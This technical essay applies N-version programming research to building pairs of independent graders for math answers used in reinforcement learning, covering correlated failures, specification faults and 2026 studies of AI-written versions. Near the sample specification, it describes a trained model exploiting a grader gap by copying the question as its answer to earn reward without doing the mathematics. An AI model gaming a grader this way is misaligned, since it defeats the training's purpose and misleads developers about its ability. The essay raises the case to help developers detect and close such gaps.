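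$$0.0001 + 0.0024 + 0.00315 + 0.00015 = 0.0058$$

For two versions, we square the difficulties first:

$$0.00001 + 0.00144 + 0.002205 + 0.000045 = 0.0037$$

Multiplying the two failure rates would predict that both versions fail on 0.0058², or 0.00336%, of inputs. The actual rate is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. The second version still helps, since one version alone fails on 0.58% of inputs. But when one version fails, the input is almost certainly $x_3$ or $x_4$, and the other version has a 64% chance of failing too.

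### The same calculation for an answer checker

The next table applies the model to graders of mathematical answers, using invented numbers. Difficulty here means the share of possible graders that give the wrong verdict, whether a false accept or a false reject.

| Kind of response | Share of responses | Difficulty | One grader wrong | Two graders wrong together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain integer | 80% | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.0000008 |
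| Equivalent fraction | 12% | 0.02 | 0.0024 | 0.000048 |
| Number with units | 6% | 0.2 | 0.0120 | 0.0024 |
| Malformed text | 2% | 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| All responses | 100% | | 0.0252 | 0.0074 |

A single grader is wrong on 2.5% of responses, and two graders are both wrong on 0.74%, about twelve times the 0.06% expected if their errors were independent. Comparing their verdicts would expose only the errors they do not share, which are about 70% of a typical grader's total. If their errors were independent, the comparison would expose 97%.

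Units and malformed text make up 8% of the responses but cause 99% of the joint errors. If programmers fixed every error on integers and fractions, a single grader's error rate would fall by 13%, but the joint rate would fall by less than 1%. Halving the difficulty of malformed text alone would cut the single-grader rate by a fifth and the joint rate by half. A developer who plans to rely on two graders should therefore focus on the responses that are hard for most graders, even if they are rare.

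The table probably understates the problem. It treats all responses with units as equally difficult, although "3 hours" may be easier to handle than "3.0 × 10³ kg·m/s²". Any variation in difficulty within a row would raise the joint error rate without changing the average. The shares also describe only one mix of responses, and training changes that mix.

Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, extended the model to versions that programmers test and repair. If every repair is perfect, testing can lower the difficulty of an input but never raise it, though the differences in difficulty between inputs may grow or shrink. In principle, testing could make the remaining difficulty equal for all inputs, and two versions drawn at random would then fail independently. Popov and Littlewood did not know what kind of testing would achieve this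 or whether it was realistic.

### When a majority vote makes matters worse

When three versions vote, the majority is wrong on an input of difficulty $\theta$ with probability $3\theta^2 - 2\theta^3$. Averaged over the answer-checker table, this gives an error rate of 1.6%, compared with 2.5% for one grader. If the versions failed independently, the rate would be 0.19%. Voting doesn't help with the malformed responses, which have a difficulty of 0.5, because at that difficulty the majority is wrong as often as a single grader.

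Majority voting makes failure more likely on inputs where more than half of the possible programs fail. Eckhardt and Lee consider a set of inputs on which 60% of programs fail. A majority vote among three programs fails on those inputs 65% of the time, and a vote among five fails 68% of the time. With enough programs, the majority is almost certain to be wrong, because it reflects what most programmers would do. If at most half of the possible programs fail on each input, a majority vote is on average at least as reliable as a single program.

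For graders, the most likely source of such inputs is the specification. If it gives the wrong rule for some kind of response, every team that follows it will write a grader with the same error. The difficulty of those responses is then 1, and adding more versions only makes the wrong verdict look better supported.

Even when every input is fairly easy, dependence between failures can make voting much less effective. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, so they tried hypothetical distributions. In one, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and each of the rest causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. A single version fails on about two inputs in 10,000. A majority vote of five fails about 90 times less often, but if versions failed independently, it would fail more than two million times less often. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, instead of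 the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

### Teams that use different methods

So far, both teams have drawn from the same population. A developer could require them to use different programming languages, algorithms or ways of testing, in the hope that they would find different inputs difficult. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to this case.

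Call the methods A and B. Each has its own population of likely programs and so its own difficulty function, $\theta_A$ or $\theta_B$. If the teams work separately, their versions both fail on a given input $x$ with probability $\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x)$. To average this over the inputs, we need the covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B) = E[\theta_A\theta_B] - E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B]$$

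Rearranging gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

If the methods are identical, the covariance becomes the variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which happens when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

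Suppose method A in the answer-checker example uses hand-written rules and has the difficulties already given. Method B uses a language model to compare the answers. It handles messy text better but is worse at recognising equal fractions. These numbers are also invented.

| Kind of response | Share of responses | Difficulty with A | Difficulty with B | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain integer | 80% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0000008 |
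| Equivalent fraction | 12% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.00043 |
| Number with units | 6% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.00024 |
| Malformed text | 2% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.00050 |
| All responses | 100% | | | 0.0012 |

The two methods have similar average error rates, 2.52% and 2.46%. One grader of each kind gives a joint error rate of 0.12%, compared with 0.74% for two graders built with method A and 0.40% for two built with B. The joint rate for the mixed pair is still nearly twice what independence predicts, even though the methods have opposite weaknesses, because both rarely err on plain integers, which make up most of the responses. The covariance would be negative only if the weaknesses overlapped even less. For example, if method B never erred on units or malformed text, the joint rate would be 0.043%, below the 0.056% expected from independent graders.

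Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between methods in two existing data sets. Littlewood and colleagues report in their review that the correlation was positive for the missile programs and negative for an experiment with deliberately seeded errors. They call the second case "rather a contrived one" and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

A different method may also be a worse one. Since $(\theta_A - \theta_B)^2$ is never negative, the two versions in a mixed pair fail together no more often than the average for an A pair and a B pair, but they can still fail together more often than the better of those two pairs. If B's programs are much less reliable than A's, two versions built with A may be the better choice despite their shared weaknesses.

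Littlewood and Miller also proved that when a system fails only if every version fails, spreading the versions as evenly as possible over the available methods is best, other things being equal. For example, with five versions and three methods, building two versions with method A, two with B and one with C is better than building three with A and one each with B and C. Back-to-back comparison of graders that return 0 or 1 fits this case, because an error stays hidden only if every grader makes it.

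The theorem does not extend to majority voting. For example, there might be three rare inputs that occur equally often, where programs built with method A always fail on the first and second, those built with B on the second and third, and those built with C on the first and third. The methods are equally reliable, but a majority vote among three programs built with A would be wrong on two of the inputs, while a vote among one program from each method would be wrong on all three.

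### Why the average does not describe a particular pair

These formulas average over every pair of programs the teams might have written, but a developer has only one pair. In the five-input example, the average joint failure rate is 0.37%, and no possible pair has that rate. In 42% of cases, one team writes program 4 and the other writes something else, and their programs never fail together. In another 36%, each team writes program 2 or program 3, and the two programs fail together on 0.85% of inputs, which is more often than the average single version fails.

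Eckhardt and Lee acknowledged that a particular pair of versions can fail together more or less often than they would if their failures were independent. Two versions that never fail on the same input, for example, do better than independence. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the average over many repetitions of the development process.

The models also depend on values that are normally unknown. Estimating $\theta(x)$ for a single input would take many more separately written programs than the two a project has when it commissions a second version. Coding agents can write dozens cheaply, but the estimate would then reflect how difficult the input is for those agents, which may differ from how difficult it is for human teams.

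Once both graders are built, a developer doesn't need the difficulty function. Each grader is either right or wrong on each input, and the developer can count the errors. The rate at which both graders fail is again the product of their separate failure rates plus a covariance, but the covariance is now between their actual errors.

Before the versions exist, a rough upper limit may be possible. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, describe a model with a fixed list of potential faults, each of which may or may not appear in a version, independently of the others. Suppose that fault $i$ appears with probability $p_i$ and affects a share $q_i$ of inputs, and that different faults affect different inputs. Both versions contain fault $i$ with probability $p_i^2$, so

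$$P(\text{both fail}) = \sum_i p_i^2 q_i \le p_{\max} \sum_i p_i q_i$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely fault. The last sum is the average failure rate of one version. If a grader misjudges at most one response in a hundred and no fault has more than a one-in-five chance of appearing, two graders will on average misjudge at most one response in 500 together. This limit is only as good as the estimate of $p_{\max}$ and the assumption that different faults do not affect the same inputs.

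### Different faults that fail together

Different faults often affect the same inputs, and in the missile programs even faults that looked unrelated made versions fail together. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) attributed this to special-case inputs that cause trouble in several parts of a solution.

Knight and Leveson recalled in their reply to critics that such coincidences puzzled them at first. They later realized that the connection lay in what each program computed along its whole execution path for a given input, and that they could not find it by examining any single faulty statement.

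The same thing could easily happen with graders. Suppose a model correctly answers "1,200." with a comma and a full stop. One grader's search stops at the comma and finds 1. Another grader removes the comma but cannot convert "1200." to an integer because of the full stop. Both graders reject the answer, though a programmer reading their code would see no common mistake.

The difficulty function covers such cases because it counts all the programs that fail on an input, whatever the reason, while the limit based on the most likely fault leaves them out. Suppose five faults each have a 10% chance of appearing in a grader, and each makes the grader misjudge the same response. The difficulty of that response is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. Two graders will then both be wrong about it about 17% of the time, even though no single fault is common.

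By contrast, the same oversight affected some of NASA's twenty versions much less than others. Five programs mishandled four failed checks between sensor faces, but Walker and Caglayan found that one of them went wrong in only 3 of the 15 possible combinations, rather than all 15, because it examined the faces in a particular order.

Brilliant and her colleagues doubted that minor differences in the development environment would do much to reduce faults that cause correlated failures. Going by the difficulty function, the reason may be that a response such as "1,200." is just as hard to parse when a team works in another building or uses a different editor.

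## Writing the specification that every team receives

Teams that never meet still work from the same specification. If it allows a tolerance loose enough to accept 10,001 when the answer is 10,000, every version will make that error, and comparing the versions will reveal no disagreement. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, count an incorrect requirement among the problems that N-version programming cannot solve. They add that DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, treats every step that developers complete before the versions diverge as a possible source of common errors. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, warned that relying too heavily on separate versions could produce "high conformity to the wrong specification". An attacker who can edit the specification can also introduce the same flaw into every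 version.

The specification matters more as implementations take less work to write. Jones discussed a project that had produced five implementations of a 23,000-line specification in *N-version programming moves the goal posts* (June 2026), and concluded that the question of correctness had moved from the code to the specification.

### Faults that came from the requirements

Specification faults tend to outlast testing. Bishop describes an experiment at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in which three teams wrote a program to shut down a reactor. Of the 104 faults, 12 came from the specification. By the end of acceptance testing, the project had removed 84 of the 92 other faults but only two of these 12, perhaps because the people who write tests rely on the same document as the programmers.

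The Project on Diverse Software (PODS) produced a more extreme result. Teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to shut down a reactor when its power rises too high. The teams developed and tested their programs separately, and the researchers then ran the three against each other to find the remaining faults (Bishop, Esp and colleagues, *PODS*, 1986). According to Bishop's later review, every fault this exposed came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of the faults were in only one version, and two were in two versions.

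The comparison exposed these seven faults because at least one team read each passage differently from the others. In two cases, two teams made the same mistake, so a majority vote would probably have chosen the wrong reading. There may be more faults, because the comparison would have missed any gap that all three teams filled in the same wrong way.

At least one shared fault did get through, because of an incorrect acceptance test. Researchers found it when they later repeated the exercise and compared their final programs with the original ones, which they had regarded as perfect. A test that every version must pass is in effect part of the specification. Developers replacing an old grader could easily make the same mistake by using its recorded verdicts as the acceptance test, since a new version would then have to reproduce the old bugs to pass.

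Knight and Leveson, by contrast, did not blame the specification for the shared faults in their missile programs. An earlier experiment had already debugged that specification, so their finding is compatible with PODS, where the programmers were experienced and worked under good quality control, and the remaining faults came from the requirements. Yet when coding agents recently wrote programs from the same missile specification, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, traced many of the coincident failures to parts of it that were especially hard or ambiguous.

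In *reliability via n version programming* (2026), a post on his blog Shape of Code, Jones writes that people often suspect a shared specification of causing the same mistakes in different versions, but that he knows of no published study. PODS and the Karlsruhe experiment are evidence that it does, though each had only three programs. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* also provides some evidence. It reports 61 faults in twenty programs, and seven of the faults were similar in several versions. Only two of the seven were difficult to detect, and ambiguities in the specification caused both.

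### How much detail to include

Avizienis wanted a specification to be complete and unambiguous while leaving the teams "the widest possible choice of implementations", but these aims conflict. If the specification is vague, the teams have to guess, and comparing their graders mostly reveals differences of interpretation. For example, one grader accepts 0.33 for 1/3 and another rejects it, although neither team has made a programming error. If the specification removes the ambiguity by describing how to do the job, every team builds the same design, with the same weaknesses.

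The dispute over the missile experiment was partly about this point. UCLA's six-language study, which used a flight-control problem from the avionics company Honeywell, had a 64-page specification. Knight and Leveson had deliberately left all information about algorithms out of their own six-page specification. In their 1990 reply, they quoted the UCLA team's report to show how little the longer document left to the programmers. It gave exact algorithms for basic operations such as integrators and filters, so programmers mainly chose which of these to write as separate subprograms. When an algorithm appeared as a figure, they generally coded it from top to bottom. They also had to output certain intermediate results for comparison, which limited how they could combine steps.

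Knight and Leveson considered the resulting designs "for all practical purposes, identical", so they were not surprised that checking the programs against each other had revealed few identical faults. A fault in a design that every team has to follow would not make the programs disagree.

Evidence also supports UCLA's approach. By Bishop's count, only two of the study's 93 faults were common faults from the specification, and procedural slips caused both. In one case text was illegible, and in the other somebody failed to act on a change to the specification. The researchers tightened their procedures, and a later flight-control experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell found no specification faults after acceptance testing. Bishop partly credits the way the organisers handled questions and corrections. But the acceptance testing was also far more extensive than in earlier experiments,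 so it is hard to say which change helped most.

In a grader's specification, detail about verdicts is useful, but detail about methods is harmful because it limits how teams can build the grader. A list of fifty responses with the verdict each should receive makes the document longer but lets teams reach those verdicts however they like. An instruction to strip punctuation with a particular pattern and then call SymPy does not.

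It is harder to decide whether to require intermediate results. The two graders that rejected "1,200." for different reasons would return the same verdict, but if each also had to return the text it judged, the outputs "1" and "1200." would show the difference. However, every team would then have to find a final answer before comparing it with the reference, which rules out a grader that judges the whole response at once. Requiring one such output is probably worth that restriction, but requiring a long series of them would bring back UCLA's problem.

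### Writing the specification twice

If errors in one specification reach every version, an obvious remedy is to write two. Ramamoorthy and colleagues tried this for nuclear reactor safety systems. According to Knight and Leveson, they started with two independent specifications in a formal language, which is precise enough to analyze mathematically, and used that analysis to check that the two were consistent. This let them find and repair faults in the specifications before anyone wrote a program.

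Kelly and Avizienis used three specifications in an experiment at UCLA, one in the formal language OBJ, one in a semi-formal design language and one in English. But the same person wrote all three, so Knight and Leveson described the specifications' independence as "syntactic only". If that person had misunderstood the problem, the error would have appeared in all three.

Changing the notation may still make the programs more varied. McVittie, Yamamoto and Kelly (1992), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Effect of Formal Specifications on Program Diversity*, examined nine versions of a communication protocol. They cite experimental evidence that the choice of formal language can greatly affect the program somebody writes from the specification.

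Bishop found that relatively formal notations reduced omissions and ambiguities, but he doubted the value of routinely using several specifications. Two specifications may differ in meaning, and then programs that correctly implement them will disagree. He expected projects to use a single good specification method unless somebody could prove the specifications equivalent. Both specifications also depend on the same requirements. Bishop lists PODS as having two specifications, and gaps in its requirements still reached the programs.

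The developer of a grader could get much of the benefit with little work by having two people separately write decision rules and boundary cases from a one-paragraph statement of purpose, compare their lists, and give the teams a single merged document. If only one of them thought of a case, or they chose different verdicts on it, the teams might also have handled it differently. This process would not correct a mistaken statement of purpose.

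### Boeing's objection to isolated teams

Keeping teams apart can also make wrong requirements harder to find. Airbus used software diversity on its A320, A330 and A340 airliners. Boeing used different kinds of processors on the 777 but decided against software diversity because, Littlewood and colleagues report, it would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers. Such communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements.

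In *Software Development for the Boeing 777*, Pehrson, a software manager at Boeing, describes 79 systems from suppliers around the world, with specifications ranging from about 100 pages to more than 10,000. He writes that these documents were the basis of an "ongoing dialog" between each system's designers and developers. Boeing also kept a database of the signals that passed between systems. In the first two months, analysis of the database uncovered more than 50,000 discrepancies, which an intensive effort then reduced to 3,000. Pehrson does not discuss separate versions, but his figures give an idea of how many mistakes a large set of requirements can contain.

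A grader's specification is far shorter, so there is less to discuss, but a wrong requirement can do just as much harm. In the experiment on misleading models, somebody needed to ask why the reward model never received the story. Teams working separately can still put such questions to the person who knows what the training is for, since they only need to be isolated from each other.

Avizienis gave the role of answering the teams' questions to a coordinating team. It collects the questions in writing, consults experts where necessary, and replies either to the team that asked or to all of them. It also stores the messages, so that if two versions have related faults, somebody can check whether the faults came from an answer. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a correction sent to every team is a form of indirect communication. A mistaken answer will therefore reach every version, just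 as a mistake in the original document would, and an answer that suggests an algorithm will make the versions more alike.

The number of questions teams ask also gives an idea of how good the document is. Bishop reports an average of 150 questions per team in NASA's experiment, which overloaded the coordinator, compared with 11 in the Iowa and Rockwell experiment. But a document that prompts few questions may still be unclear, because a programmer who sees only one possible reading has no reason to ask.

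### A procedure for graders

The experiments suggest the following steps.

1. State the intent in a sentence or two, and then the rules that decide the verdict. A programmer who knows the intent can notice when a rule defeats it.
2. List everything the grader will receive, and check that a knowledgeable person could judge a response from those inputs alone.
3. List the boundary cases and their verdicts. Decide each verdict by hand, without consulting the old grader.
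4. Leave out algorithms, and do not give the teams the original code. A team that reads the old checker may copy its tolerance along with its structure.
5. Appoint a coordinator who answers questions in writing and logs them. Each answer should give a rule and an example, not a method.
6. Treat every question as evidence of ambiguity, even if the answer seems obvious, since another team may have guessed instead of asking. Correct the document, send the correction to every team, and check that each has acted on it.

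A short specification for the answer checker might read as follows.

> 1. The grader rewards a response only if its final answer correctly answers the question. Ignore the reasoning.
> 2. The inputs are the question, the response and the reference answer. Treat the reference answer as correct.
> 3. Return 1 to accept the response or 0 to reject it, along with the text you judged. If the program cannot finish, return an error, not 0.
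> 4. The final answer is whatever follows the last "Answer:" in the response. If there is nothing there, return 0.
> 5. An answer is a single integer, decimal, fraction or expression, such as 3√2, with or without a unit.
> 6. Return 1 if the final answer has exactly the same value as the reference, and 0 otherwise. No question asks for a rounded answer, so allow no tolerance.
> 7. Ignore spaces, a full stop at the end, and commas that separate thousands.
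> 8. If the reference has a unit, the answer needs one too, but it may be a different unit for the same quantity.

The boundary cases would accompany these rules.

| Reference answer | Final answer in the response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1200 | 1,200. | 1 |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | 1 |
| 3 hours | 3 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 or 15 | 0 |

This document prevents most of the errors described so far, and two careful teams could build graders from it without asking for clarification. But suppose the question is "What is 17 × 24?", the reference answer is 408, and the model writes "Answer: 17 × 24". Rule 5 allows expressions because some questions have answers like 3√2, and 17 × 24 equals 408, so both graders return 1. The specification has no rule requiring the model to carry out the calculation, and both teams naturally assumed that an expression with the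 right value was enough.

This fault is much worse than accepting 10,001, because the model can exploit it without doing any mathematics. If it gets a hard multiplication wrong in seven responses and copies the question in the eighth, GRPO gives the copy an advantage of about +2.65 and makes copying more likely. Copying also works when the task is to write 6/8 in lowest terms.

The developer could add a rule that answers must be in their simplest form, with 3√2 and 3/4 as examples to accept and 17 × 24 and 6/8 as examples to reject. The teams might then disagree about 1/√2, but comparing their graders would reveal that. To find the original gap, somebody has to start from the grader's purpose instead of its rules. One way is to run the finished versions on responses that plainly deserve no credit, such as a copy of the question or a long list of numbers. If both versions accept one of these,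 they share a fault, even though they agree with each other and with the specification.

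## Choosing who or what writes the versions

Once the specification is ready, a developer has to decide who or what will write the graders. The second version could come from another human team, a different AI model, or the same model run again, perhaps in another programming language or with a different prompt. Coding agents, which are AI models that can edit files and run programs, have made every option except the human team cheap. Three studies in 2026 measured how often AI-written versions fail in the same cases.

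### What another version costs

Jones notes on Shape of Code that N versions by human authors cost about N times as much as one, which was a major obstacle to N-version programming. Coding agents have lowered the cost. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026), two agents wrote 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages. A typical first engine in a mainstream language cost an estimated $2 to $30. Engines in harder languages, which included COBOL and the eight-command language Brainfuck, cost $60 to $480. A chess engine usually has 500 to 5,000 lines, so another answer checker in Python or Java, which is a shorter program, should cost a few dollars.

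People still have to test the versions and compare them. In *Jas*, Hickey (2026) describes how he built the five implementations of a 23,000-line specification that Jones had discussed. All five are drawing programs, which he wrote with AI help in about 120 evening hours. The work grew in proportion to the number of versions, and manual testing took the largest share of his remaining time. He found most of the gaps in the specification while building the second version. The third revealed some subtler ones, and later versions mainly confirmed that his corrections had reached every program. This is one developer's impression of one project, but it suggests that adding a second reward grader helps much more than adding a fifth.

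### The missile experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave agents the missile specification and the same kinds of aids Knight and Leveson's students had received. They combined five agent programs (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with various models to make 23 combinations, and asked each to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. They did not suggest an algorithm in the prompt.

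Of these 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that passed the same kind of acceptance test as the students' programs. Twelve of the others never delivered the required program, five delivered one that crashed immediately, and four delivered one that gave wrong outputs. The researchers then ran the 48 programs that passed on a million random inputs.

Most of the versions were excellent individually. Twenty-seven never failed, compared with six of the 27 student programs. But there were 429 inputs on which two or more versions failed together, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

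The 429 observed coincidences are less than four times the 115 expected if the programs failed independently, compared with tenfold in 1986, but one bad program distorts the comparison. It failed 10,469 times, so often that some of its failures would coincide with others by chance, and it accounts for roughly 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Without it, the expected number would be about 30 and the observed number would still be 429, about 14 times as many.

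One geometrical mistake caused 419 of the 429 coincident failures. Some of the fifteen conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For example, a circle of radius 2 around (2, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), but their circumcircle has a radius of 4.25. If the given radius is 3, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points do not fit. The mistake affected two of the conditions and caused the same number of coincident failures in each of the three languages.

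The agents made this fault by using the wrong formula for a clear question, whether three points fit inside a circle. Ron and colleagues blame weaknesses in the specification for most of the shared faults, but that explanation is not convincing here. A rarer fault did come from an ambiguity in the specification, which left open which way round to measure an angle. Rounding makes the two ways give different results, much as in the students' cosine mistake.

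Changing the agent or the language helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs when the same agent had written both, compared with 55% when different agents had. The figures were 63% for pairs in the same language and 55% for pairs in different languages. The quality of the author seems to have mattered more, since none of the 11 admitted programs from Codex failed at all.

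The experiment covers one problem, and each configuration ran only once. The specification has also been public for decades, so the models' training data may have included solutions to it.

### How little voting did against the shared fault

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and decided each output by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful.

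The bad program greatly raises the first average. The other 47 programs average 173 failures. Two good programs always outvoted the bad one on the inputs where it failed alone, so no group failed more than 419 times. But the worst groups still failed on all 419 inputs affected by the circle mistake.

The paper does not give the number of programs with that mistake, but its published counts imply 18. Ron and colleagues do not report this estimate, which is reconstructed from their counts. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 never failed and 5,452 did. If 18 programs contain the mistake, 5,406 groups include at least two of them. The rest of the failing groups number 46, which is exactly how many groups include any particular pair of programs. This fits a second, rarer fault shared by just two programs. No number other than 18 fits both these counts and the published average.

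| Average failures per million inputs | One program | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Circle mistake (estimated) | 157 | 131 |
| Everything else (estimated) | 230 | less than 0.1 |
| Total (published) | 387 | 131 |

On an input affected by the circle mistake, 37.5% of single programs fail and so do 31.3% of the groups. Voting removed only a sixth of those failures, though it removed nearly all the others, because a difficulty of 0.375 is too close to one half for voting to help much. If the bad program is left out of the groups too, the average falls from 173 to about 123, so voting improved reliability by a factor of about 1.4, rather than 3.

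A developer could have found the bad program with an ordinary test, because it fails on one input in a hundred. The circle mistake affects only one input in 2,400 and is common among otherwise good programs, so a second version is most useful if it exposes faults like this.

### Different models, languages and prompts

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered far more problems and separated the effects of model, language and prompt. The researchers gave twelve models 224 programming-contest problems. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of five languages and three prompts. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, about 41% of the total, and simulated majority votes among the rest.

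They counted a vote as a success only if the majority was right on every test for the problem. To measure how much the vote gained from diversity, they compared its actual improvement with the improvement that independent failures would have given:

$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{R_{\text{vote}} - R_{\text{one}}}{R_{\text{independent}} - R_{\text{one}}}$$

Here the $R$ terms are the probabilities of success for the actual vote, the average single program, and a vote among programs that fail independently. A share of 1 means the vote did as well as it would have if the programs failed independently, and a share of 0 means it did no better than the average single program.

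On average, a single program succeeded 88% of the time, three programs 90% and five 91%. Voting achieved 43% of the possible gain with three programs and 44% with five. These success rates are hard to reconcile with the paper's other counts, in which only 68% of the retained programs passed every test. The comparisons between kinds of group are probably more reliable.

| Programs in the group | Share of gain, three programs | Share of gain, five programs |
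|---|---|---|
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| Different models | 44% | 44% |
| Same language | 37% | 37% |
| Different languages | 44% | 44% |
| Same prompt | 41% | 42% |
| Different prompts | 44% | 44% |

Running the same model again captures only about a quarter of the possible gain, and adding more runs does not help. Changing the model makes the largest difference, and changing the language makes a smaller one. Changing the prompt makes almost no difference, even though one of the three prompts asked for an unconventional solution.

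Failures coincided even more on edge cases, such as inputs at the largest permitted size. On these, 72% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, compared with 66% on ordinary inputs. The advantage of using different models, measured by how far coincident failures exceeded chance, also roughly doubled on edge cases. This matters for graders because they make most of their errors on unusual responses.

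The choice of models also matters. Groups of programs written by GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. With two weak models, Ministral 3 and the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder, voting among five programs was worse than using one. The most reliable pair of models succeeded 97% of the time, but GPT-OSS alone succeeded 98%. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise developers to test the best single model before paying for several versions. All twelve models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so the success rates are out of date, but the order of the options may still hold.

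The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, which asked whether values on a grid were connected, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same underlying error of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring its layout. Although their failures varied on the available tests, this shared error might make them fail together on other inputs.

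It is less clear whether the best models are the best ones to pair. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which looked at wrong answers to questions instead of faulty programs, found the opposite. When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they were more accurate, came from the same developer, or shared an architecture. Models from different developers can still fail on the same questions. In a small test reported in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all gave wrong answers to six of 46 difficult science questions.

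### Pairing a human author with an AI

In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) compared programs written by AI models with thousands that people had submitted to a programming-contest website before AI assistants were common. Fourteen models wrote up to 2,000 programs each for three small mathematical tasks, in C, C++, Java and Pascal.

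The researchers counted a pair of programs as failing only when both were wrong, which matches back-to-back comparison of two graders. For each kind of pair, they divided the failure rate of one program by the rate at which both fail. If two programs fail independently, each with probability $p$, this ratio is $p/p^2$, or $1/p$. To compare programs of similar quality, they removed the worst programs from each pool until the average failure rates matched.

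| Task and average failure rate | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | Independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, one in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, one in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

In both tasks, the mixed pairs failed together about half as often as the better of the two unmixed kinds. In the first task, this was close to the rate expected if failures were independent, but in the second it was still about 250 times that rate.

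The first task shows why people and models can complement each other. A program receives two numbers and finds the longest of the sequences that start from the numbers between them. About 43% of the human programs failed on 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs. Exactly 3,725 inputs have the larger number first, so these programmers probably assumed that the smaller number would come first. Programs from the commercial models failed on only about 2.5% of those inputs. The task is well known, and the models may have learned about this mistake from online discussions, an advantage they would not have with a new grader.

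Some of the study's other large ratios are weak evidence of diversity. In the third task, Factors and Factorials, the ratio was 2,093 for pairs of human programs and 1,206 for pairs of AI programs, which Almeida and colleagues take as a sign that the human programs were more diverse. But the human pool contained 2,091 perfect programs and the AI pool 1,205, so each pool seems to have had only one or two faulty programs after the filtering. Suppose one program out of $n$ is faulty and fails on a share $q$ of inputs. The average failure rate is $q/n$. A random pair fails only if it draws the faulty program twice, so its failure rate is $q/n^2$. Dividing the first rate by the second gives $n$, the number of programs in the pool.

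Almeida and colleagues warn about a ratio of 2.9 million for human programs paired with programs from small models that run on a developer's own computer. They attribute the ratio to the small models' scattered errors and say that the human program provided almost all of the pair's reliability. A pair can therefore improve greatly on the average even when its second version is poor.

The same caution applies to their results on programming languages. For the 3n+1 task, pairing AI programs in C++ with AI programs in Java gave a ratio of 44,378, more than twice what independence predicts. The ratio for human pairs was 193. The authors conclude that changing the language makes a model construct its algorithm differently, but this result comes from one task and from pools of mostly perfect programs. Nogueira and colleagues found only a modest effect across 224 problems, and the circle mistake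 appeared in all three languages in the missile experiment.

Almeida's team also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 made pairs of AI programs more diverse in two of the three tasks, but in Factovisors the number of usable programs fell from 3,723 to 1,964. The higher temperature did not change the benefit of pairing an AI program with a human one.

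A mixed human-AI pair is the most promising combination in these studies, but it may be hard for a developer to obtain. The people in this experiment wrote their programs unaided. If a human team in 2026 lets a coding agent write its grader, the developer pays for a human team but gets another AI version.

### Assigning different methods

Developers of safety-critical systems have long tried to make versions differ by giving the teams different languages, tools or algorithms, a practice called forced diversity. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) reviewed the practice for the British nuclear industry in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*. They warned developers not to assume that programs will fail differently because the projects were set up differently, since the difference in failures can be measured only afterwards. They advised developers to separate the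 teams first, adopt any other measure that is cheap and has no obvious drawback, and then spend money where the versions seem most likely to fail together.

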